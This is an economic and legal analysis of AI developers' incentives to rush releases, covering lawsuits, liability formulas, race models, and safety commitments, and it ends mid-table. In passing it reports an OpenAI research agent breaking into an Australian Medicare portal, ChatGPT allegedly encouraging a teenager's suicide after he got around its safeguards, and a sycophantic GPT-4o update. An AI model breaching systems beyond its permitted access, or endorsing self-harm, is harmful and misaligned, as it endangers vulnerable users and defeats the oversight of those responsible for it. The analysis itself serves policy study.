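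Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he got around its safeguards.

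The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut its testing short to beat a rival. They say its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14, and moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13. They allege, citing press reports, that OpenAI reduced months of planned safety evaluation to a week. They also say Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

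If this is true, it is an unusually clear case of preemption, because OpenAI took a risk with its product to be one day ahead. But extra time might not have prevented the harm. The Raines infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions. On requests for self-harm instructions, the model scored 100% in those tests but only 73.5% in longer conversations, and Adam talked to ChatGPT for months. A week of testing long conversations might have found the fault, which another month of single questions would probably have missed. To show that the rush contributed to the harm, the family would need evidence that OpenAI would have used the extra time for better tests.

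In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing. Some early rulings are of little help in predicting who will win. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit from the family of a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. OpenAI had argued for dismissal because the family was also suing in a state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

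### Claims by governments

State governments have more money than families and can sue on behalf of everyone in the state. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new suits against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while testing too little between releases. Florida's attorney general had sued in June, naming Altman as a defendant alongside the company.

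Deception claims avoid some of the difficulty of proving what caused a particular death, because a state can focus on whether what OpenAI told the public was true. But developers can easily reduce their legal risk by promising less, for example by no longer calling an assistant safe for teenagers, without making the assistant any safer.

A recent settlement with Meta gives some idea of how much states can collect. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes proposed terms under which Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta would also limit the hours that under-18s spend on Facebook and Instagram, block most notifications at night and during school, and accept an independent auditor. The settlement still needs a court's approval, and it concerns features of those two networks and does not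 mention AI chatbots. It therefore shows what a company might pay for a slow harm to young users. Some assistants may also cause such harm, but the settlement does not establish what their makers would pay.

Meta's $17 billion settlement is small compared with its revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*). If Meta pays in ten equal yearly installments, each $1.7 billion payment equals about three days of revenue, and the whole settlement costs about $10.4 billion in today's money at a 10% annual discount rate. A deal that took the same yearly share of OpenAI's current revenue would cost about $420 million a year. The restrictions on use may cost Meta more than the payments, because it earns money from the time people spend on its apps.

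The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating developers under its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. It has demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

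### How much a developer should pay

Choi and colleagues show that requiring a developer to pay for all the harm it does can lead it to wait too long before releasing an assistant, because the developer receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose that a safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives users a further benefit of C, and that an unsafe one does D of harm. A firm without rivals then chooses the best release date for society if it has to pay

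**L = D/(1 + C)**

for an unsafe product. With D at 100 and C at 4, L is 20. The firm receives a fifth of the benefit, so it should pay a fifth of the harm.

The table assumes perfect tests, so the only reason to release early is to have a safe product on the market sooner.

| What the firm pays for an unsafe product | It releases early if the chance of an unsafe product is below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% |
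| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

Early release benefits society when the risk of harm is below 4.8%, and a firm that must pay 20 for harm has the same limit. At a 3% risk, early release makes society 1.85 better off, but a firm that must pay 100 waits because it would lose 2.03. At a 10% risk, a firm that must pay only 5 gains 0.4 by releasing early, while society loses 5.5.

The formula is about the timing of the release and leaves out fairness to victims. If the developer pays 20 for 100 of harm, the victims bear the other 80 unless someone else compensates them. The formula is also hard to apply because nobody knows C precisely. Users of a free assistant may gain many times what the developer earns from them, and if C is 9 instead of 4, the share of the harm the developer should pay falls from a fifth to a tenth.

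### Liability when two developers race

Even a correct L doesn't stop two firms from racing. In the earlier example, tests were perfect, the chance of an unsafe product was 10%, the first-mover share was 0.8, and each firm paid 10 for an unsafe product. That amount is correct if C is 1 and D is 20. Society and the two firms together would then do better if the firms waited, but each firm releases early to take customers from the other. The table gives each firm's expected profit as L rises.

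| L | If the rival waits: release / wait | If the rival releases: release / wait | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **0.629** / 0.473 | **0.423** / 0.216 | Both release early |
| 12 | 0.429 / **0.473** | **0.323** / 0.216 | Both release early or both wait |
| 15 | 0.129 / **0.473** | 0.173 / **0.216** | Both wait |

With liability at 12, a firm releases only if it expects its rival to, and at 15 it waits whatever its rival does. The outcome changes at about 11.6 and 14.1, so in this example liability must be about 40% above the level that suits a single firm to reliably end the race.

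Setting L that high makes firms too cautious when there is no race. A firm without rivals that had to pay 15 would hold back a product with an 8% chance of being unsafe, even though releasing it early would make society 0.24 better off. A court would therefore need to know how fiercely developers compete as well as how much harm they did. Choi and colleagues suggest using liability to align the firms' joint interest with society's, and other means to deal with the race.

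### Why developers pay less than that

Victims often can't prove what caused the harm. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if a court finds such a duty, the plaintiff has to show that the gunman would have acted differently without ChatGPT, and he may have had many other reasons for what he did.

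Payments also come late. Suppose victims win one case in four and collect six years after the release. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the developer expects to pay about 14% of the harm in today's money, unless courts add interest. If the developer should bear 20% of the harm, courts would have to award about 1.4 times the damage. American juries can do this through punitive damages, which George Mason University (2026) discusses in slides on chatbot liability, but they usually reserve them for conduct much worse than an ordinary mistake.

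A firm that can't pay for all the damage from a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Trillion-dollar valuations have raised the limit on what AI firms could pay, but haven't removed it. If investors are right that OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, it could pay for at most an eighth of a catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage.

Some victims don't know that anything has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, as reported by Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show how slowly the news travelled:

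| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing billions of runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency uses for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email |

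OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The breach seems to have cost the company little directly, though it led the Australian government to set up a taskforce and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027.

The agency apparently learned of the breach only because OpenAI looked for it and then reported it. Heavy liability can discourage developers from doing either, because a developer that doesn't search its records has less to report. To counter this, a law could require developers to report such incidents and set a much larger penalty for hiding one than for causing it.

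The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product, so delaying the release would not have protected the portal. Longer testing might even have made such a break-in more likely, unless OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet.

### The law in the United States

Under strict product liability, a maker pays for the harm a defective product does even if it was careful. Garcia's case against Character.AI depended partly on whether this rule applies to a chatbot. The company called its chatbot a service, but the judge treated it as a product for claims about specific design features. The judge also wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. According to National Law Review, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service in the California cases, so other courts will have to decide the same question.

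Developers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from being sued over content that other people supply. It has often protected social networks, where users write the posts. The defence looks weaker for assistants because they write their own answers. Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over an assistant's design instead of its answers.

To win a claim over a faulty design, a plaintiff often has to show that a safer design was feasible. With a car, an engineer can point to a stronger fuel tank. National Law Review notes that this is harder with a language model, because nobody programmed its particular answers and even its developer can't fully explain them. A plaintiff may do better by pointing to a safeguard the developer could have added around the model, such as a rule that ends a conversation after repeated signs of danger. That could lead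 developers to add more such safeguards without spending more time testing the model itself.

### The new European rules

The European Union has settled some of these questions in law. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data.

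The Directive also makes it easier to prove what caused a harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The company can then try to show otherwise. In the example above, s would rise from 14% to 28% if these rules let victims win half of their cases instead of a quarter.

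The Directive also makes it riskier to sell a product first and fix it later. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from the maker's own update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. OpenAI therefore couldn't use this defence for an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

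The Directive still leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped a government agency like the one in Australia. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a fine for following bad tax advice. Most claims expire ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. A company escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can, within limits, choose to keep the company liable. A developer can't use this defence merely because it skipped a test that others knew how to run.

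### Business customers and insurers

A business that builds an assistant into its own service often pays for the assistant's mistakes, even if another company wrote the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars after a chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies several competing businesses. The businesses pay for accidents, so they will pay more for a safer AI model, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may still spend too little, because it receives only part of what its safety work saves the businesses. For example, if $1 million of extra safety training would save the businesses $3 million, but the developer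 could raise its fees by only $750,000, it would not do the training. The analysis covers frequent small errors and excludes catastrophes.

Many of Anthropic's business customers can leave at short notice, so a fault that costs them money should hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a developer whose users mostly pay nothing. But these customers have little reason to leave over a fault that harms only strangers.

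Insurance could solve the problem of late payment by charging careless developers higher premiums every year, long before anyone sues. But insurers have few past losses from which to calculate those premiums, and a single fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business cover. A developer without insurance pays its own claims, so it still has an incentive to avoid losses up to the value of its assets, but no insurer inspects its testing.

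### Whether heavy liability would delay useful products

Critics of heavy liability point out that people also suffer when a good product arrives late. If an assistant helps patients recognise a dangerous illness, some will come to harm during six extra months of testing. They can't sue over the delay, so courts rarely see them, though they do see people whom a product has injured. The formula supports this objection, since a firm that pays for all the harm but receives only a fifth of the benefit waits too long to release.

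Holding companies liable for harm can reduce the supply of useful products. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove most American manufacturers out of the market and caused shortages, although the vaccine saved far more children than it could have harmed. Tsoy similarly finds that strict minimum safety standards could slow the adoption of AI or make a developer leave the market.

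The objection is much weaker when developers pay for only a small part of the harm, as most do on the evidence so far. It also applies more to medical advice than to images of undressed strangers, where it is hard to see what benefit a delay would postpone.

In 1986, the US Congress responded to a vaccine shortage by creating a fund that compensates injured children without a trial over fault, and it later financed the fund with a tax on each dose. A similar fund for assistants could pay victims quickly and let useful products stay on sale. But if every developer paid the same charge per user, none would save money by testing longer.

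## How the number and likeness of competitors change the incentive

Liability changes what a developer pays for harm, but governments can also influence how many developers there are and how easily customers can leave them. A firm without rivals has nobody to race, so having fewer developers would probably reduce some of the harms from assistants, but not others.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to every team. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth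 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that rarely makes up for a lack of skill, but if µ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by being reckless.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning is worth e times the level of safety more than losing to an equally careful rival. But each of the n teams already has a 1/n chance of winning, and a team that would have won anyway now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when safety is

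**µ/(e × n)**

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team suffers from its own shortcuts only if it wins, and with more teams it wins less often.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to work out the chance of disaster when e is 1.

| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
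|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

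Knowing more about rivals also tends to make the race more dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. When µ and e are both low, though, public information can be safer than private information. AI developers' knowledge of each other falls between these two cases. They can test each other's released models, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two AI firms, assumes that rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay.

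For a company, e is similar to the first-mover share, since both measure how much worse it is to come second. But the modeled race has a single winner and no customers, so it describes a contest for a decisive breakthrough better than the launch of another assistant.

Two more recent models also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a developer with more rivals hurries more because it bears a smaller part of the shared danger and has more competitors to take the prize from. In the paper's main example, two developers each put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable, three put in 50% and four put in 95%. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then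 81%. These figures follow from assumed inputs, including the 75% chance of catastrophe with three developers, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the real risk.

In the example, the prize also stays the same size however many developers compete for it. In a real market, more competitors usually lead to lower prices, so being first may earn a developer less.

### What rivals are good for

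Customers can punish a developer only if they have a competitor to switch to. In the first invented example, releasing six months early gained a firm $110 million, $60 million of it from being ahead of a rival, and did $300 million of extra harm. Without a rival, the firm would gain only $50 million, but it would also lose fewer customers over the assistant's faults.

Suppose courts make the firm pay for 10% of the harm from faults that users notice, most of which are too small to sue over, and 20% of the harm to strangers. Suppose also that if the firm has a rival, it loses another $90 million from customers who leave over noticeable faults.

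| Millions of dollars | Faults that users notice | Harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| With a rival: gain from early release | 110 | 110 |
| With a rival: cost to the firm | 120 | 60 |
| More profitable choice | Wait | Release now |
| Without a rival: gain from early release | 50 | 50 |
| Without a rival: cost to the firm | 30 | 60 |
| More profitable choice | Release now | Wait |

Here, competition makes the firm more careful about giving bad answers and less careful about helping criminals. A firm can neglect its users once it has beaten its rival, as Microsoft did when it went five years without releasing a major new version of Internet Explorer. A merger between AI developers could therefore reduce the danger to strangers while making the product worse for its users.

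A market with one dominant model also has a single point of failure. Choi and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's warning that if banks, hospitals and other critical services all rely on a few models, one flaw could disrupt them at the same time. A second supplier provides a backup, but only if its model doesn't have the same flaw. Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. Choi and colleagues' formula for correlated risks gives these probabilities:

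| How alike the two models are | At least one is faulty | Both are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks (ρ = 0) | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Partly alike (ρ = 0.5) | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Identical risks (ρ = 1) | 1% | 1% |

A hospital that can switch between two models is in trouble only if both are faulty. It loses much of this protection if the models are similar, since even partly similar models are about 50 times as likely to fail together as unrelated ones. A criminal needs only one faulty model, so a second supplier increases the danger of misuse, especially when the two models are different.

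### Whether only a few developers will survive

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that AI could become very concentrated. According to Choi and colleagues, the paper describes a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster than its rivals can. The leader could eventually get far enough ahead to dominate the market. Choi and colleagues add that the rising cost of training reduces the number of developers a market of a given size can support.

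Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They say that training the best model is very expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. They also think user data matter less than they used to, because developers now improve models largely by training them on hard problems in virtual environments, where a computer can check the answers. They would leave the market alone for now, since some market power can encourage innovation.

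So far, the evidence fits Goldstein and Salib's view better. ChatGPT's share of users has fallen, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. But a few years of close competition don't rule out Korinek and Vipra's loop, because it could become stronger as AI does more of the research.

The incentive to release early depends on what developers expect as well as on the eventual outcome. A developer that expects one permanent winner has a strong reason to release early, even if that winner never emerges. If it expects rivals to copy each advance within months, it has much less to lose by testing for a few more months.

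### Why similar products strengthen the rush

In the earlier example of two firms with perfect tests, a lead mattered later only if both products turned out to be safe, because otherwise the firms didn't share the market. When the products are alike, a firm whose product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so it gains more by being first.

Suppose each product has a 40% chance of being unsafe, tests are perfect, and a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market if both products are safe. Suppose also that releasing early costs the firms a combined expected 0.1 times one period's profit.

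| How alike the products are | Chance that both are safe | Expected gain from being first | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks | 36% | 0.072 | Each firm releases early only if it expects the other to |
| Identical risks | 60% | 0.120 | Both release early, whatever they expect |

A believable promise to wait would be enough to prevent the race if the products are unrelated, but each firm would break its promise if they are identical. Likeness matters less when the danger is low. If each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, making them identical rather than unrelated raises the chance that both are safe only from 81% to 90%.

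Similar products can also make firms wait for each other, because each firm can learn more about its own product from the other's release. Choi and colleagues find that, in the case they analyze most fully, similarity generally worsens whichever problem a market already has, whether rushed releases or too much waiting. Similarity can therefore slow releases when tests are poor and the first-mover advantage is small.

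AI assistants are probably fairly alike. Their developers use similar methods, train on much of the same public text and hire researchers from one another. Many smaller companies build their products on the same few models. A developer could choose a different design to make its assistant less like the others, but it would pay for the experiment while its rivals and the public got part of the benefit.

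### Business customers as a source of pressure

Many people use an assistant through another company, such as a travel agency with a chatbot on its website. In Tsoy's October 2026 model of this supply chain, the AI developer first decides how much to spend on safety. Each of these companies, which pays for its own accidents, then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally chooses how much to sell.

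More safety data make accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the last. The developer's data help every business. A business's own data help only that business, but they suit its work better. Each business therefore adds just enough to reach the level of safety it wants. If it wants 100 units and the developer supplies 60, it adds 40. If the developer raises its contribution to 80, the business adds only 20, and the customer is no safer. The developer can make the product safer only by supplying more than 100 units.

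Competition makes each business want more safety data, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Suppose five businesses sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each business wants about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's total profit.

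When a developer has few business customers, adding another lowers each business's profit and so the amount it is willing to spend on safety. When there are many, the developer can spread the cost of its own safety work over more customers, so it does more of that work. The developer also does more safety work if it charges a fixed subscription instead of a fee for each use.

If rival AI developers were added to this model, a business could lower its fee by threatening to switch, but Tsoy expects that spending on safety would stay the same. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the developer has no effect on safety in the model, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees.

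This makes business customers a useful source of pressure, especially where they compete hard and pay for accidents. They can also use their contracts to hold a developer liable where individual users couldn't sue. But a travel agency has no reason to pay for protection against a cyberattack on somebody else. Tsoy's model also leaves out the release date, so it doesn't show whether businesses would accept a later launch in return for a safer product. Businesses that compete on having the newest tools might push the developer to release sooner.

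### Making it easier to leave

Data portability duties require a company to let people take their data to a rival. They reduce switching costs, which lowers A, the later profit from being ahead. They can also raise s, the developer's share of the harm, because customers can leave more easily after a bad experience. Both effects favour waiting. If portability cut A from $60 million to $30 million in the example above and left s unchanged, the firm would release early only if it expected to bear less than 27% of the harm, down from 37%.

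Existing law may not go far enough to have that effect. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has let people transfer personal data they gave a company, but regulators' guidance excludes what the company inferred about them, which may make up much of an assistant's memory. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud services to remove obstacles to switching, which should help businesses more than individuals. Portability also creates a safety risk, because someone could move years of private conversations to a developer with poor security.

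Interoperability rules would require assistants to work with the same tools, and perhaps with each other. The rules would matter most if agents began to deal mainly with other agents, because they would let a developer join late without being cut off. But if every assistant used the same faulty standard, they could all fail together.

Limits on exclusive defaults, like those in the Google search remedies, also reduce A. Suppose a place on a popular phone is worth $20 million a year to an assistant's developer. At a 10% discount rate, a five-year exclusive deal is worth about $83 million, while a one-year deal is worth $20 million. A developer that misses the one-year deal can bid again the following year, so it has less reason to rush. But the phone maker may still accept the highest bid rather than choose the safer assistant, unless it also pays for some of the harm.

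### Public computing

Governments can give researchers outside the large companies access to computing power and data, as the National AI Research Resource does in the United States. Choi and colleagues recommend this to encourage different approaches, which would make products less alike. It could also help independent researchers find faults and trace harm to its source, so that developers pay for a larger share of the harm. It would do little to reduce a leader's advantage soon, because spending on academic computing is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that leading developers have committed to spend.

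A government could build its own frontier model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that a cautious public competitor or consolidation among private firms can improve welfare under some conditions. But a public developer that tried to keep up with the leaders would add another competitor to the race, and it would struggle to stay cautious if politicians judged it by whether it was winning.

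### Open-weight models

Goldstein and Salib say that open-weight models consistently match the best models from about six months earlier. That figure dates from early 2026, and the gap may have narrowed since for some tasks. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

When open-weight models closely follow the leading model, being first is less valuable because the leader soon has to compete with a model anyone can download and run. Choi and colleagues therefore favour public support for open-weight models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers an ideal case in which every developer immediately publishes its findings on capability. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer bears all the danger its own research adds, so they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases fall short of this ideal because they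 come late and leave some research secret. The findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the paper's economic model leaves out.

Open-weight models can also weaken the case for waiting. Suppose that all $300 million of harm in the example comes from criminals using the assistant, spread evenly over the six months. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after three months, it might halve the value of being ahead, to $30 million, and the firm's gain from early release would fall to $80 million. But criminals can use the open-weight model for the last three months, so waiting prevents only $150 million of harm. The firm now releases early if it expects to pay less than 53% of that $150 million, up from a threshold of 37%. If the open-weight model took six months to appear and still halved the value of being ahead, the threshold would be 27%.

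By these estimates, a closed developer can still give defenders about half a year of extra time by holding back a model that is good at hacking. The extra time may be longer if open-weight developers learn partly from the answers of released closed models, because holding back the closed model would then delay those developers too.

Open weights also bring back the problem of likeness, because if hundreds of companies build on one free model, its faults will appear in all their products. Tsoy points out that businesses using an open-weight model would generally get less safety training in total, because they would lose the work that a commercial developer does for all its customers.

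Government funding for open-weight models can make the race less profitable, but it can also make each mistake last longer, because developers can't withdraw these models after finding a serious fault. The government could require the developers it funds to offer their models as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. Developers could then fix some faults while they still controlled every copy, though the delay would make being first somewhat more valuable.

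## Whether developers can hold back on their own

Developers that would all earn more by waiting may be able to avoid a race without a new law or a different market. They face the same choice with every new model, so each can wait as long as the others do and start racing if one releases early. Economists use the same idea to explain how rival firms can keep prices high without signing an agreement.

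### When waiting can last

Suppose each developer earns h per period while all of them wait. One that breaks ranks earns d in that period, after which everyone races and earns r per period. Each developer gives the next period a weight of δ compared with this one, so δ is 0.9 if it values a dollar next period at 90 cents today. It then expects a total of h/(1 − δ) from waiting and d + δr/(1 − δ) from breaking ranks. Waiting is at least as profitable if

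**δ ≥ (d − h)/(d − r)**

If h is 5, d is 8 and r is 3, δ must be at least 0.6. A developer that releases early gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later period. If the two firms in the earlier example, with perfect tests and k at 0.8, faced the same choice with every generation of models, δ would have to be at least 0.76 for them to keep waiting.

A firm that discounts future profit by 10% a year gives next year's profit a weight of about 0.91. If each period lasts a year, this ordinary degree of impatience need not start a race. But the threshold also depends on several other factors, which the table varies one at a time.

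| Change to the example | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Rivals take two periods to notice a breach | 0.77 |
| Rivals take four periods to notice | 0.88 |
| Rivals never notice | No weight is enough |
| The developer that broke ranks stays ahead and earns 4 per period in the race | 0.75 |
| Caution attracts staff and customers, so each earns 6 while all wait | 0.40 |

A developer also gives the future less weight if it expects the contest to end soon. If there is a 40% chance each year that one firm wins for good, a weight of 0.91 falls to about 0.55, and developers stop waiting even in the first row.

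Developers can respond to a rival that breaks a pact only if they can detect the breach. Everyone sees a public launch, but outsiders can't easily see how many weeks of testing came before it, or whether a firm has started training its next model. Quartz (2026) reported that when Anthropic declined to pause alone in June 2026, it argued that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a firm that kept going while others paused could take the lead. Developers should therefore find it easier to keep a pact about launch dates than one about testing or training.

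### Promises with exceptions

Leading developers have published rules for handling the most serious risks, and their promises increasingly depend on what rivals do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, such as helping people make biological weapons, to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A section on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in that area if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

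OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another developer would raise the danger whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. This makes sense for criminal misuse, since a criminal refused by one assistant can use another, but it makes less sense for models that might do harm on their own initiative, because each such model adds a separate danger.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. One worry is that the least careful developer could set the level of protection for everyone. The promise to stay more protective only partly prevents this. Two developers that had both made the promise couldn't undercut each other, but a third that had promised nothing could pull both down almost to its own level.

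OpenAI came under pressure in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on standard tests. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025) pointed out that Google had declared a "code red" of its own over ChatGPT three years earlier.

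A code red doesn't have to shorten safety testing, but it makes a delay harder to defend inside the company. OpenAI's code red also led the company to postpone advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping, PPC Land reported. Agents that act for their users can do more damage than a chatbot, so competition happened to delay some of the riskier products.

Anthropic had made a stronger promise. In September 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It gave up that promise in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

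In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises delay in some circumstances. The last row of the table follows from what the policy omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such a case | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
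| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No delay |

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Choi and colleagues' model partly supports this, since one firm's caution in the model usually doesn't reduce the harm if its rival releases anyway.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had struggled to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low. Laboratory trials might show that the risk is high, but they take so long that a stronger model is out before they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections for later levels, such as security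 against the best-equipped national spy agencies.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change, and that the old version did some good. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

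In the repeated game, a conditional promise to wait works better than an unconditional one, because rivals can race against a developer that always waits without provoking it to race too. But the developer has to start by waiting and stop when it sees a rival race. Anthropic's second promise applies only once the company has strong evidence that everyone else is being careful, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to judge. If every developer adopted that rule and none could tell whether the others were being careful, none would wait.

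### Giving defenders the model first

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web.

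*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) studies when such a head start is worth the delay. In the paper's model, a developer decides how many weeks defenders will have a new AI model to themselves. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The chance that a weekly attempt at a step succeeds depends on the AI model. For example, an attacker who has found a flaw has a 14% chance each week of writing a working exploit with Opus 4.6 and a 26% chance with Mythos Preview.

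The average wait for each step is one divided by its probability. For a single flaw, adding up the steps gives:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
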